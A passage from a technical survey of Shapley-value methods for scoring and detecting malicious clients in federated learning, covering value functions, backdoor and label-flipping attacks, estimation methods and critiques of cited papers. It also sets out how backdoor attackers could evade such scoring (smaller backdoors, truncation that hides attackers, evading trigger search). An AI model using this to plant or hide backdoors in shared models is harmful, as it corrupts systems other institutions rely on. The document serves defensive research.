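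The claim is wrong if it refers to all research, because Wang and colleagues had already published two ways of estimating Shapley values in 2020. One averages a client's contributions over randomly drawn joining orders. The other, called group testing, estimates the differences between clients' values from the performance of randomly chosen coalitions, and requires fewer tests when many clients take part in a round. They calculated how many tests each method needs to keep the error within a chosen limit with a chosen probability. They also used the values for detection, by inspecting clients from the lowest value upward. Nagalapatti and Narayanam then introduced S-FedAvg, which estimates the values during training and turns them into probabilities for selecting clients. FedSV cites neither paper, although it updates its clients' scores with a formula of the same form as the one in S-FedAvg.

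The criticism is harder to judge if it refers only to BatFL. The chapter by Li and colleagues has a section on implementing the algorithm, tests of detection on text and images, and an analysis of computing overhead. Testing detection requires a way to calculate the scores and a rule for acting on them, so the chapter probably covers both at least in part. But it appeared three years after the conference paper and may contain new material, and its headings don't show whether the explanation is complete enough for someone else to repeat the work. Otmani and colleagues may therefore be right that the 2021 paper left these steps open, but the 2024 chapter makes it doubtful that they stayed open.

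### Common ground and open choices

In both proposals, the server judges a client by what it adds to groups of other clients. Both were proposed with health care in mind, where a few institutions might train a model together. A small number of clients suits the method because there are fewer coalitions to test. Nagalapatti and Narayanam mention growing interest in systems with only tens of clients and leave faster estimates for thousands of clients to future work.

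Questions about BatFL's value function and detection rule remain unanswered. S-FedAvg specifies more but leaves unspecified three details that can change the outcome.

The value of the empty coalition has to be defined separately, because the server builds a coalition's model by dividing the sum of its updates by the number of members, which is impossible when there are none. Nagalapatti and Narayanam mention the usual convention of setting this value to 0. The server could also use the accuracy of the shared model before the round, as Wang and colleagues do. With exact Shapley values, the choice shifts the values of all five clients by the same amount, so it does not affect their order within the round.

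The value assigned to the empty coalition affects what a negative Shapley value means. Suppose the empty coalition has value 0 and a harmful client's update alone gives a model with 50% accuracy. The client comes first in one fifth of the orders, which adds 0.10 to its Shapley value. Its value is negative only if it lowers accuracy by more than 12.5 points on average in the other orders. With ten sampled orders, a client's value also depends on how often it happens to come first. If every client alone would produce a model with 90% accuracy and later arrivals change little, a client that comes first four times gets about 0.36, and one that comes first once gets about 0.09.

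The scale of the accuracy also matters, because softmax depends on the absolute differences between scores. The table shows the selection probabilities for six relevant clients with equal scores and four irrelevant clients with half that score, with accuracy measured first as a fraction and then in percentage points.

| Scale of accuracy | Score, relevant | Score, irrelevant | Chance that the first client drawn is irrelevant |
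|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 37.6% |
| 0 to 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.003% |

On the first scale, the scores make almost no difference, since a random draw would pick an irrelevant client 40% of the time. On the second, irrelevant clients are almost never drawn, but a relevant client that scores only three points higher than another is about twenty times as likely to be drawn first, and the server may keep choosing the same few clients. The definition of the game does not specify which scale to use. Since S-FedAvg trained smoothly in the experiments, the scores there were probably far enough apart to influence the selection.

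Finally, Nagalapatti and Narayanam give no rule for deciding which clients to suspect. The label correction needs one because the server has to choose which clients to alert, although selecting clients by probability does not. The need would be even greater if the server were to expel attackers. Otmani and colleagues argue that softmax selection is unsuitable for separating honest clients from malicious ones and takes many rounds to arrive at a good selection.

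## What the early proposals assume about the value function

Any rule for selecting or excluding clients can use only what the value function measures. In both the federated Shapley value and S-FedAvg, the server combines a coalition's updates into a model and measures the model's accuracy on labelled data that the server holds. This assumes that the data are correctly labelled and represent the inputs the model will receive. It also assumes that the server can see each client's update, that the combined model can substitute for one trained from scratch on the coalition's data, and that accuracy falls when a client does harm.

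The first assumption is awkward because federated learning is meant to keep data away from the server. Otmani and colleagues criticise some robust averaging rules for requiring "a clean, representative validation dataset on the server", but their own detector, FedSV, scores clients on test data.

The second assumption also conflicts with common practice. Wang and colleagues write that in a typical round of federated learning, the server collects "an aggregate of the participant updates", but their algorithm needs each update separately. A server that uses secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates, cannot run it.

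### Subset models and retrained models

To measure a client's effect on a model, a server would ideally compare a model trained with the client from the start to one trained without it. The game in each round instead builds every subset model from the current shared model, which already contains earlier updates from all clients, including those outside the coalition. The scores therefore measure only the effect of a client's update in that round.

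Scoring each client's update within a single round suits a detector insofar as the server has to decide whether to use that update, but it can hide lasting damage. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in round 5 and trains honestly afterwards, and the server knows the trigger and measures how often it works. In round 5, the trigger works 80% of the time in every coalition that includes the attacker and never in the others, so the attacker's Shapley value for trigger success is 80 points. In round 6, every subset model starts from a shared model that already has the backdoor. If one round of training doesn't remove it, the trigger works 80% of the time with or without the attacker, so the attacker's value is 0. Retraining each coalition's model from scratch would still expose the attacker in round 6, because a model trained without the attacker would never have had the backdoor.

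Song, Tong and Wei compared scores from subset models with scores from retrained models, but none of their clients was malicious, so their results don't show how well subset models reproduce the effects of a deliberate attack.

### The limit that follows from symmetry

The fourth assumption, that accuracy registers the harm, leads to the most serious limit. Let m be a client that plants a backdoor and h an honest client. The subset formula gives the difference between their Shapley values:

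φ(m) − φ(h) = Σ [s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S ∪ {h})]

The sum is over all coalitions S that contain neither client, and s is again the number of clients in S. The weights add up to 1, so the difference is a weighted average of the change in accuracy when m replaces h.

If m adds as much ordinary accuracy to every coalition as h does, each term is 0 and the two Shapley values are equal, as the symmetry condition requires. No threshold can then exclude m and keep h. By the same formula, if replacing h with m never changes accuracy by more than half a point, their Shapley values differ by at most half a point.

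Any score that depends only on the coalitions' values, and not on the clients' names, must be the same for m and h, so a more exact calculation or another such scoring formula doesn't help. For example, their leave-one-out values are equal because the full set performs exactly as well without h as without m. To separate them, the server needs a different value function or other evidence.

In their 2020 experiment, Wang and colleagues used Shapley values based on ordinary accuracy to find backdoor clients. This was possible because those clients contributed less to the main task than most honest ones, so they did not meet the condition for equal scores.

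The type of attack may have reduced the attackers' measured contribution, in addition to the many backdoor images in their training batches. Wang and colleagues used model replacement, in which an attacker enlarges its update so that averaging does not dilute it. If ten clients take part and the attacker multiplies its update by ten, the average of all ten contains the intended change once. But a subset model built from the attacker's update alone contains ten times the intended change, and one built from the attacker's update and one other client's contains five times. Such models probably classify ordinary images badly. Leave-one-out does not evaluate these small coalitions, which could explain why Shapley values worked better for detecting the attackers. This is a conjecture, because Wang and colleagues do not state how much the attackers enlarged their updates.

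An attacker could try to avoid detection by using fewer backdoor images and keeping its update at normal size. Li and colleagues write that a backdoor only slightly changes a model's original decision boundary, so this may work. It would probably also weaken the backdoor, in which case an accuracy-based detector would limit the damage even without finding the attacker. Wang and colleagues did not vary the share of backdoor images, so their experiment does not show how strong a backdoor can become before the attacker's score drops.

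### An honest client with a class of its own

The value function can also make honest clients look harmful. In this invented example, clients A and B hold pictures of cats and dogs, and client C holds only pictures of deer. The current shared model cannot recognise deer. The table gives the accuracy of each subset model in per cent.

| Coalition | Cats and dogs | Deer |
|---|---|---|
| None (shared model before the round) | 60 | 0 |
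| A | 70 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 100 |
| A and B | 74 | 0 |
| A and C | 66 | 60 |
| B and C | 66 | 60 |
| A, B and C | 72 | 50 |

C's update makes the model mistake some cats and dogs for deer. If the validation set contains no deer, the server has only the middle column. C's Shapley value is then −5.3, while A and B get 8.7 each. A server that excluded clients with negative values would lose the only client with deer data. It also could not distinguish C from a malicious client that labels cats as deer, since both could produce the same middle column.

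C's Shapley value on deer alone is 70. Because Shapley values are additive, C's overall value is −5.3 × (1 − p) + 70 × p if deer make up a share p of the validation set. This is positive only when p exceeds about 7%. If 5% of the animals the model will be used on are deer, C's value is still about −1.6 on a perfectly representative validation set.

In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study clients who hold all or most of the data for some class, whom they call Mavericks. They assume that all clients are honest and that the test data resemble the clients' combined data. They conclude that even under these assumptions, Shapley values underrate Mavericks, mainly in early rounds, and that the Mavericks' scores later approach those of other clients. In their first experiments with Mavericks, choosing clients by Shapley value led to slow training and had no clear advantage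 over random choice.

Huang and colleagues' mathematical argument is less convincing. They define a client's influence as the model's loss (its prediction error) with the client minus the loss without it, so a helpful client has a negative influence. They argue that removing a Maverick harms the model more than removing an ordinary client, so the Maverick has the lower influence, and they interpret this as underrating. But by their own definition, a lower influence means that the client reduced the loss more. Their argument holds only when the Maverick is alone in the coalition, because a model trained on a single class has a high loss. Similarly, in the deer example with 5% deer, C lowers accuracy by 4.5 points when it joins first but raises it by 0.6 points when it joins last.

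Huang and colleagues also call a score fair if a client's share of the total score is close to its share of the data, a standard that matters more for payment than for detection. A client with 30% of the data and 10% of the score may be underpaid, but this is no reason to suspect it. A detector would wrongly flag the client only if its score fell low enough to resemble an attacker's.

One remedy is to score each class separately, as Nagalapatti and Narayanam had suggested. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) bases its client selection method, FedMS, on per-class Shapley values and a measure of each class's difficulty. In the example, C's value of 70 for deer would stand out even if the validation set contained few deer. But if it contained none, the server could not calculate a value for that class.

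### Honest clients with the same data

Clients with duplicate data have a different problem. Suppose that A's update raises accuracy by 6 points, and that B and D hold identical data, which also raise it by 6 points. A together with B, D or both raises it by 12, since the second copy adds nothing. (This ignores that two copies carry more weight in the average than one.)

B adds 6 points if it joins before D and nothing if it joins after D. Each case occurs in half of the joining orders, so B's Shapley value is 3. D also gets 3, while A gets 6. If D had not taken part, B would have received 6 for the same update.

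A server that excluded all clients below the average of 4 would remove both B and D and lose 6 points of accuracy. It could avoid this by removing one client at a time and recalculating, because B's value rises to 6 once D is gone. Scores shrink as more clients hold the same data, and five such clients would score 1.2 each. Duplication alone never makes a useful client's value negative, so a threshold of zero would be safe if the server could calculate the values exactly. But scores vary randomly between training runs, and a value close to zero can easily fall below the threshold.

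### What different value functions register

Accuracy changes only when the model's answer to a validation image changes between right and wrong. Loss also reflects the model's confidence. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If an attack lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer usually stays correct and accuracy does not change, but the loss on that image rises from 0.11 to 0.51. A server that uses loss can therefore notice some damage earlier.

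Because of this sensitivity, a single image can account for much of the total loss. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct class for 99 images and 0.001 for the hundredth, the hundredth accounts for 40% of the loss. A few wrongly labelled or unusual validation images could therefore determine which clients look malicious.

A server without validation data could measure how similar a coalition's average update is to the average of all updates. However, that average depends on the same clients the server is evaluating. If two honest clients send +1 for a model parameter and three attackers send −1, the overall average is −0.2. Only the attackers' updates have the same sign as this average, so the honest clients look suspicious.

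A test for hidden triggers avoids the symmetry limit because it measures the backdoor itself. Suppose an attacker and an honest client both have a Shapley value of 5 points for ordinary accuracy, and the attacker also has a value of 80 for trigger success, as in the earlier example. If the server subtracts a tenth of the trigger's success rate from each coalition's accuracy, then by additivity the attacker's score falls to 5 − 8 = −3, while the honest client's score stays at 5.

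The server normally doesn't know which trigger a backdoor client uses. The book by Li and colleagues covers triggers that attackers hide in images by steganography or build into text from look-alike characters. It also has a section on evading Neural Cleanse, a method that searches a trained model for possible triggers. If the server tests for the wrong trigger, a backdoor client gets the same score as it would without the test.

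| Value function | Wrong labels or reversed signs | Backdoor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on validation data | Registers them if answers change | Registers only side effects on ordinary inputs | Ignores changes in confidence |
| Loss on validation data | Often registers them earlier | Registers only side effects on ordinary inputs | A few images can dominate |
| Similarity to the combined update | Registers them if the update points in an unusual direction | Registers it only if the update stands out | Attackers in the majority set the standard |
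| Test for hidden triggers | Does not register them reliably | Registers it if the server finds the trigger | The trigger is usually unknown |

### Client rankings beyond accuracy

The choice of metric also changes the ranking of honest clients. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scores the same clients by the model's accuracy, fairness, reliability and resilience. The fairness score compares how often the model gives a certain answer for each of two groups. Reliability is the share of predictions that stay the same after random noise is added to the inputs. Resilience is the share of correct predictions that remain correct after small changes to the inputs designed to cause errors.

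Pejo used images, film reviews and census records, with either 4 or 20 clients and both IID and non-IID data. He trained for ten rounds and repeated each experiment five times. He left out the first round because it would have dominated the scores. He compared the ranking by accuracy with each of the other three rankings, using a fast approximation of the Shapley value.

With 20 clients, the rankings were almost unrelated, with every rank correlation between −0.1 and 0.1. Pejo writes that this holds in all but a few of his settings, but with four clients, 11 of the 16 correlations were outside this range. The four-client correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.31, which is still far from agreement. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since two rankings that are mostly noise would also be unrelated.

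The negative correlations were strongest with four clients and non-IID images, where clients that raised accuracy tended to lower reliability and resilience. This is consistent with how training went: accuracy rose while reliability and resilience fell from about 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3. A detector that used resilience as its value function might therefore have flagged the clients that raised accuracy most.

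All of Pejo's clients were honest, so his results show that a low rank on one metric is weak evidence of malice, but not which metric detects attackers best. Resilience concerns attacks on a finished model through altered inputs, and a client can reduce it without sending a malicious update.

### Trusted data without a coalition game

A detector based on Shapley values uses validation data that the attackers do not control and averages over many coalitions. Either could explain its success. Otmani and colleagues compared FedSV with Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that keeps several updates), the trimmed mean and the median, none of which uses trusted data. FedSV performed better when half the clients were malicious. But rules without trusted data lose their guarantee at that point, so a much simpler score based on trusted data might have done as well. Otmani and colleagues attribute FedSV's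 success at high proportions of attackers to its use of test data.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2026, use trusted data without a coalition game. In each round the server tries every client's step separately and measures how much it reduces the loss on the server's own data:

drop of client i = f(x) − f(x − γ × g_i)

Here x stands for the current model, g_i for the gradient that client i sends, γ for the step size and f for the loss on the server's data. The server gives each client a weight that combines its previous weight with its share of all positive drops in the loss. It leaves out any client whose step fails to reduce the loss in the current round, even if that client had a high weight before.

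In a coalition game whose value function is the negative of the loss, this drop in loss is v({i}) − v(∅), the contribution client i makes when it joins first. Bant thus uses one of the many terms that the Shapley value averages. With ten clients, it needs eleven tests per round, including one of the current model, while exact Shapley values need 1,024.

Molodtsov and colleagues tested the method on data that included heart recordings from five hospitals. The server had only 100 recordings of its own, taken from a public collection. In one attack, four of the five hospitals sent the average honest gradient multiplied by −0.5. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Two earlier defences, Zeno and FLTrust, also use trusted data. Zeno scores gradients on validation data, while FLTrust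 compares each update with one the server computes itself.

| Method | No attack | Random gradients, 60% malicious | Reversed average, 80% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with the Adam optimiser | 0.811 | 0.126 | 0.036 |
| Zeno | 0.787 | 0.089 | 0.066 |
| FLTrust | 0.800 | 0.174 | 0.125 |
| Bant | 0.830 | 0.809 | 0.676 |

A server can therefore withstand a malicious majority without averaging over coalitions. But the poor results of Zeno and FLTrust show that success also depends on how the server uses its trusted data. The experiments also included wrong labels and an attack that imitates the scatter of honest gradients, but no backdoors. Bant would have the same difficulty with backdoors as an accuracy-based Shapley value, because it gives equal credit to any client whose step reduces the ordinary loss as much as an honest client's.

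Bant still depends on representative data. Molodtsov and colleagues criticise Zeno and similar methods for requiring a sample of all clients' data when those data differ, and assume instead that honest clients have similar data. Their bound on the remaining error contains two terms that further training does not reduce. One grows with the differences between honest clients, and the other shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the server's sample.

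Scoring clients one at a time has advantages over the Shapley value in some of the cases above. Two clients with duplicate data both receive full credit, because neither has to share it with the other. An attacker's score also doesn't shrink when other attackers do the same damage. However, a client with a rare class may look harmful alone and useful in a group. In the deer example, C's score becomes positive when deer exceed 9% of the validation set if the server tests C alone, 7% with the Shapley value, and about 4% with leave-one-out. Averaging over coalitions therefore makes this false alarm less likely than testing each client alone, but leave-one-out makes it even less likely.

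Tests of single clients can also miss harm that arises only in combination. If the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped, averaging steps that each reduce the loss gives a step that also reduces it. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Molodtsov and colleagues therefore propose a second version, AutoBant, in which the server searches for the weights that make the combined step reduce the loss most. AutoBant's theoretical guarantee covers more types of model than Bant's, but AutoBant did worse in several tests. With 60% of the hospitals sending wrong labels, its F1 score was 0.276, compared with 0.777 for Bant. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute AutoBant's weaker results under other attacks to its search method, which leaves attackers with small weights instead of removing them.

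The best evidence that averaging over coalitions helps remains the comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which Shapley values were better than leave-one-out values at finding backdoor clients when both used the same trusted data. But that comparison did not include a score for each client alone, and Molodtsov and colleagues did not include a Shapley-based method. An experiment that compared all three scores on the same validation data and attacks would show whether the additional tests are worth the extra computation.

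## Estimating Shapley values quickly enough to act during training

To act on Shapley values during training, a server must recalculate them every round, before it combines the updates or at least before it picks the next clients. To get exact values, it has to build and test a model for every coalition of clients. There are 2ⁿ coalitions of n clients, including the empty one, so ten clients require 1,024 tests per round and twenty require 1,048,576.

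When Liu and colleagues timed an exact calculation for ten clients with non-IID digits, testing the subset models took about 98.5% of the time. KhademSohi and colleagues used a desktop computer with a graphics card and needed about 0.2 seconds for what appears to be 40 tests of small models, or about 5 milliseconds per test. At that speed, calculating exact values would take about five seconds a round for ten clients and almost an hour and a half for twenty.

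### The cost is 2ⁿ, not n!

Several papers give a much larger number. Otmani and colleagues write that an exact calculation must go through all orderings of the clients, "which is done in O(N!)". *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives a figure of 10! = 3,628,800 retrained models for ten clients. Sarzaeem, Hoseini Najarkolaei and Aref (2025), in *Shapley Value for Federated Learning*, also relate the amount of computation to the number of orderings.

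A server that stores its results can compute exact Shapley values by building one model per coalition, however many joining orders there are. As with the five clients in S-FedAvg, many orders share the same coalitions. The 3,628,800 orders of ten clients pass through only 1,024 different ones. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) describes two methods, evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions or averaging over all orders, but the second needs no more models than the first. Anyone who counts orders instead of coalitions will think ten clients require millions of models, and will settle for an approximation when exact values would take seconds.

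There is probably no fast way to calculate exact Shapley values for larger groups. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* that exact calculation is NP-hard without assumptions about the value function.

One can also make each test faster. Sarzaeem and colleagues spread the validation data over several machines in coded form, so that clients cannot learn the data and tune their updates to them. For a linear model scored by squared error, 23 machines can each process 100 coded examples instead of 1,000, and the data stay hidden even if two of the machines collude. The scheme works only for models that are polynomial functions of their inputs, which excludes most neural networks, and it does not reduce the number of subset models to test.

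### Sampling joining orders

When there are too many coalitions to test, the server can average over a random sample of orders. Wang and colleagues do this separately in each round:

1. The server tests the shared model as it stood before the round.
2. It puts the round's m clients in a random order.
3. It includes their updates one at a time in this order, tests the model after each addition, and records the change in accuracy for the client it has just added.
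4. It goes back to the shared model, draws a new order and repeats step 3.
5. After the last order, it averages each client's recorded changes.

Every order is equally likely, so the average equals the Shapley value in expectation. Step 4 returns to the shared model before each new order, but Wang and colleagues' pseudocode sets the starting accuracy only once, before the first order. A programmer who copied it literally would compare the first client of each later order with the full group of the previous order. The estimates would then add up to almost zero instead of to the round's improvement, and this error alone could give honest clients negative scores.

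Wang and colleagues also calculate how many orders are enough. Let accuracy lie between 0 and r, let ε be the largest acceptable error, and let δ be the acceptable probability that any client's estimate is further off than that. The required number of orders is

(2r²/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

For ten clients, with accuracy as a fraction (r = 1) and both ε and δ at 0.05, this is 800 × ln 400, or about 4,800 orders. Each order takes ten tests, so sampling needs about 48,000 tests, compared with 1,024 for exact values. By this formula, sampling needs fewer tests than exact calculation only when there are at least 17 clients.

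The formula gives enough orders for every possible game, which can be far more than a server needs. It covers even a client that raises accuracy from 0 to 100% in half of the orders and lowers it from 100% to 0 in the other half. Real updates usually cause much smaller changes. Otmani and colleagues use a formula based on the actual variance of a client's contributions, which requires variance/(δε²) orders. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, this gives 20 orders for the same ε and δ, but the guarantee then covers only one client at a time and the server has to estimate the variance first. If the server stores and reuses test results, even 4,800 orders of ten clients take at most 1,024 tests.

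However, an error of 5 percentage points is too large for most rounds. If ten clients share an improvement of 0.4 points late in training, their average value is 0.04 points. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of orders required under both formulas. Variation from training itself adds to the sampling error.

### Stopping an order early

Liu and colleagues observed that the first client in an order always appeared to contribute a lot and the last ones very little. Truncation makes use of this. Once a coalition's accuracy is close to the full group's, the server stops testing and records 0 for the remaining clients in that order.

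Liu and colleagues' GTG-Shapley truncates within rounds and also skips rounds that barely affect the final scores. It adds guided sampling of client orders, because with purely random orders a client may come near the end every time and look useless. One way to prevent this is to give every client a turn at the front. Liu and colleagues report that GTG-Shapley closely approximates the actual Shapley values and is much more efficient than earlier methods, especially with non-IID data.

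Truncation assumes that the contributions it leaves out are close to 0, which is plausible for honest clients with similar data but not for attackers. Suppose the honest clients raise accuracy by 3 points in one round and an attacker lowers it by 3. The shared model then does not improve, so a server that skips rounds without improvement misses the attack.

Truncation within a round can also hide an attacker. In the three-client game from the introduction, the honest clients A and B reach 50 points each alone and 70 together, but only 60 when the malicious client C joins them. If the server stops evaluating an order once the coalition is within 12 points of the full coalition's 60, it stops after the first client in every order that begins with A or B. It then measures C's contribution only when C comes first and has nothing to damage, so C's estimated value rises from −10 to 0.

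A smaller tolerance does not always reduce the error from stopping early. KhademSohi and colleagues stop adding clients in an order once the current group's accuracy exceeds the full group's accuracy minus a tolerance. They argue that no later client can then add more than the tolerance, and that the estimates remain unbiased. This argument overlooks clients that lower accuracy. A and B together reach 70 points, 10 more than the full group, so the orders A, B, C and B, A, C both stop before C joins, however small the tolerance. As a result, C's estimated value is −6.7 instead of −10.

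Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ShapleyFL*, measured the error in estimated Shapley values with twenty clients per round, in a setting where malicious clients randomly distorted their updates. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1. Their reference was an estimate from 2,000 random orders, because exact values would have required over a million tests. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of orders from 80 to 400 reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.24 to 0.09 without truncation, but only from 0.19 to 0.16 with it.

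Truncation did better at first, but further sampling hardly improved it, as one would expect if the method has a systematic error. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it was already worse with 80 orders (0.17 compared with 0.10). These figures compare equal numbers of orders, so they don't account for the tests that truncation saves.

### Controlling the positions

As with S-FedAvg, some of the error in estimates from random orders comes from the positions clients happen to get. Stratified sampling, which Otmani and colleagues describe for FedSV, removes this error. For each client, the server draws a fixed number of orders for every position the client can have, then averages the results across positions.

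In the three-client game, C contributes 0 in first position, −20 in second and −10 in third, whatever the order of the other two. Sampling one order for each position therefore gives C's exact Shapley value, −10. Stratified sampling helps most when a client's contributions differ greatly between positions but little within each position. In other cases it does no harm, provided the server draws equally from all positions.

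Drawing separate orders for each client would waste tests, since a single order provides a contribution for every client. The server can avoid this by rotating one order. For example, rotating A, B, C gives B, C, A and then C, A, B, so each client takes each position once. The averages from these three orders are 36.7 for A, 33.3 for B and −10 for C, close to the exact values of 35, 35 and −10.

Otmani and colleagues also derive a sufficient sample size for stratified sampling, but it includes the number of positions as a factor, which does not follow from their own variance formula. With twenty clients, the resulting sample size is twenty times larger than necessary.

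Another way to control the positions is to use each random order a second time in reverse, a form of what statisticians call antithetic sampling. A client that comes early in one order comes late in the other, so a score that is too high in one may offset a score that is too low in the other. If f is a client's contribution in the random order and f′ its contribution in the reverse, the variance of their average is

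½ × [Var(f) + Cov(f, f′)]

The covariance is 0 for two independent orders, so reversing an order helps only if it makes the covariance negative. The three-client game is a counterexample to the claim by Otmani and colleagues that reversal produces this negative correlation and that the strategy "works perfectly" in federated learning.

| Order and its reverse | Average for A | Average for C |
|---|---|---|
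| A, B, C and C, B, A | 40 | −5 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 40 | −20 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 25 | −5 |
| **Variance, order and reverse** | **50** | **50** |
| **Variance, two independent orders** | **62.5** | **33.3** |

Pairing each order with its reverse makes the score of the honest client A more precise but that of the attacker C less precise. A contributes most when it comes first, so a high contribution in one order is paired with a lower one in the reverse. C does the most damage when it comes second, joining a single honest client, and with three clients it is still second in the reverse order. Each pair therefore either counts C's worst position twice or misses it. The variance of the estimated gap between A and C also rises, from 129 to 150.

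Reversed orders work well for clients whose contribution steadily shrinks or grows with the number of clients already present. Stratified sampling also covers the middle positions, so it is safer when attacks are expected and this pattern can't be relied on.

### Owen sampling

Owen sampling, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, draws coalitions directly instead of joining orders. The server chooses a probability q and includes each of the other clients with that probability, independently of the rest. Let e(q) be client i's average contribution to coalitions drawn in this way. The Shapley value is the average of e(q) over all q from 0 to 1:

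φ(i) = ∫₀¹ e(q) dq

For C in the three-client game, exactly one of A and B is present with probability 2q(1 − q), and C then contributes −20. Both are present with probability q², and C then contributes −10. This gives e(q) = −40q + 30q², and its integral from 0 to 1 is −10, which equals C's Shapley value.

In practice the server uses only a few values of q. FedOwen, a method by KhademSohi and colleagues, uses two, ½ and 1. At q = 1 all other clients are present, so the contribution is the leave-one-out value. In the game, C gets −12.5 at ½ and −10 at 1, which average to −11.25. A gets 31.25 instead of 35. Drawing more coalitions does not remove this error, and only more values of q can reduce it. KhademSohi and colleagues found that using more values improved the trained model modestly but required more computation.

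Their printed algorithm does not match the integral either. At each value of q, the server draws a group and lets only its members join, in random order, so a client outside the group gets 0 for that draw. Even without truncation, this would give A a value of 27.5 and C a value of −6.9 in the game. KhademSohi and colleagues also attribute a lower variance to "antithetic twins", meaning the same coalition with and without the client, but every marginal contribution compares such a pair.

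KhademSohi and colleagues gave every estimator the same budget of 40 tests per round for ten clients, then compared the accuracy of the final model when the server used the scores to select clients and weight their updates. The reported benefit is therefore higher accuracy rather than fewer tests, with improvements of up to 23% over competing methods. But their method's accuracy differed from that of plain random orders by less than one percentage point in 23 of 30 settings. GTG-Shapley led to a less accurate model than plain random orders in 29 of the 30.

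The settings varied in how unevenly the data was divided among classes and clients, and none included attackers. Final accuracy is also an indirect measure of how good the estimates are. A comparison with exact values, which take only 1,024 tests for ten clients, would measure the estimation error directly.

### Estimating differences instead of totals

A detector that looks for the lowest-scoring clients needs only the differences between clients' scores, because an error that shifts every score equally doesn't change those differences or the ranking.

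Sampling is more likely to rank two clients wrongly when the gap between their values is small or the sampled difference varies widely. Suppose an attacker's value is 1 point below an honest client's, and the difference between their contributions has a standard deviation of 5 points across orders. The attacker still has about a 26% chance of ranking above the honest client after 10 sampled orders, and about a 2% chance after 100. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 points would lower the chance after 10 orders to about 6%.

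Kolpaczki and colleagues analyse this for a related task, finding the k players with the highest Shapley values. Their players are the input features of a model, but reversing the sign of the value function turns the task into finding the k lowest. For a broad class of sampling methods, they show that the mean squared error of the scores depends only on how much each player's own contributions vary. Their guarantee of finding the right k players also depends on how the samples of different players are correlated. The variance of the difference between two clients' contributions is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so the comparison is more precise when the contributions rise and fall together.

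Using the same random order to measure two clients' contributions tends to increase the variance of the difference between them, because when one client comes early, another has to come late. In the three-client game, the difference between A's and C's contributions has a variance of 258 when the server uses the same order for both and 192 when it draws a separate order for each.

The server can avoid this by comparing the two clients directly. By the formula in the discussion of symmetry, the difference between their Shapley values is an average of v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {C}) over coalitions S that contain neither. In the game, S is either empty, which gives 50 − 0 = 50, or contains only B, which gives 70 − 30 = 40. The average is the correct gap of 45, and the variance is 25. If the server already has the results for the empty coalition and the full group, two random orders take four tests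 in total, as do two direct comparisons. The variance of the estimated gap is 129 with the orders and 12.5 with the comparisons. Direct comparison has lower variance because both coalitions have the same size and the same other members, whose effects largely cancel out.

Sun and colleagues build their estimator on this idea. The server picks one reference client and compares every other client with it, drawing the same number of coalitions S of each size. In their experiment with twenty clients, the method had a lower error than random orders at every sample size. With 80 samples on CIFAR-10, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.24 for random orders. But each comparison takes two tests, and if the counts follow the published algorithm, the method used almost twice as many tests as random orders at the same nominal sample size. The table compares results that used similar numbers of tests.

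| Method | Samples | Tests, approx. | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 160 | 3,200 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Differences | 80 | 2,900 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Random orders | 320 | 6,400 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Differences | 160 | 5,800 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Estimating differences worked better with about 3,000 tests, but the advantage disappeared by about 6,000. This method suits a detector that works during training, when there is time for relatively few tests. Even 3,000 tests would take about 15 seconds per round at 5 milliseconds each.

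Group testing, the other method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares all pairs of clients at once. The server repeatedly draws a random group and tests its model. It chooses group size k with a probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(m − k), so very small and very large groups are the most common. For clients i and j, it adds the accuracy of every group that contains i but not j, subtracts the accuracy of every group that contains j but not i, and ignores the rest. It then divides by the number of tests and multiplies by

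Z = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1))

The result estimates the difference between the two clients' Shapley values. To obtain the values themselves, the server estimates one client's value separately and adds the differences to it. An error in that estimate shifts every client's value by the same amount, so a server that only needs a ranking can skip this step.

Each test provides information about many pairs, so the number of tests needed grows only as (log m)², compared with m log m for random orders. Wang and colleagues still recommend random orders for small groups and used them in all their experiments.

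With ten clients, for example, Z is about 5.7. If every subset model had an accuracy of 90%, the true difference between the Shapley values of any two clients i and j would be 0, but each test would contribute +5.1, −5.1 or 0 to the estimate. After 1,024 tests, which would be enough to calculate the values exactly, the estimated difference would still typically be wrong by about 9 percentage points. The server can remove most of this noise by subtracting the shared model's accuracy from every test result. This leaves the expected difference unchanged, because a group is as likely to contain i without j as j without i.

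A server can also save tests by sampling some clients more than others. Kolpaczki and colleagues describe methods that take more samples of players close to the boundary between the top k and the rest, since a player clearly on one side doesn't need a precise score. They also propose drawing one coalition and measuring every player's contribution to it, so that five tests provide comparable contributions for four players. In their experiments, the methods that estimated all values most accurately were not always the best at finding the top k. But all these methods need k in advance, and a server rarely knows how many clients are malicious. The server can't infer that number from differences between scores, because some client has the lowest score even when all of them are honest.

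## 2023 to 2026: turning Shapley values into decisions about clients

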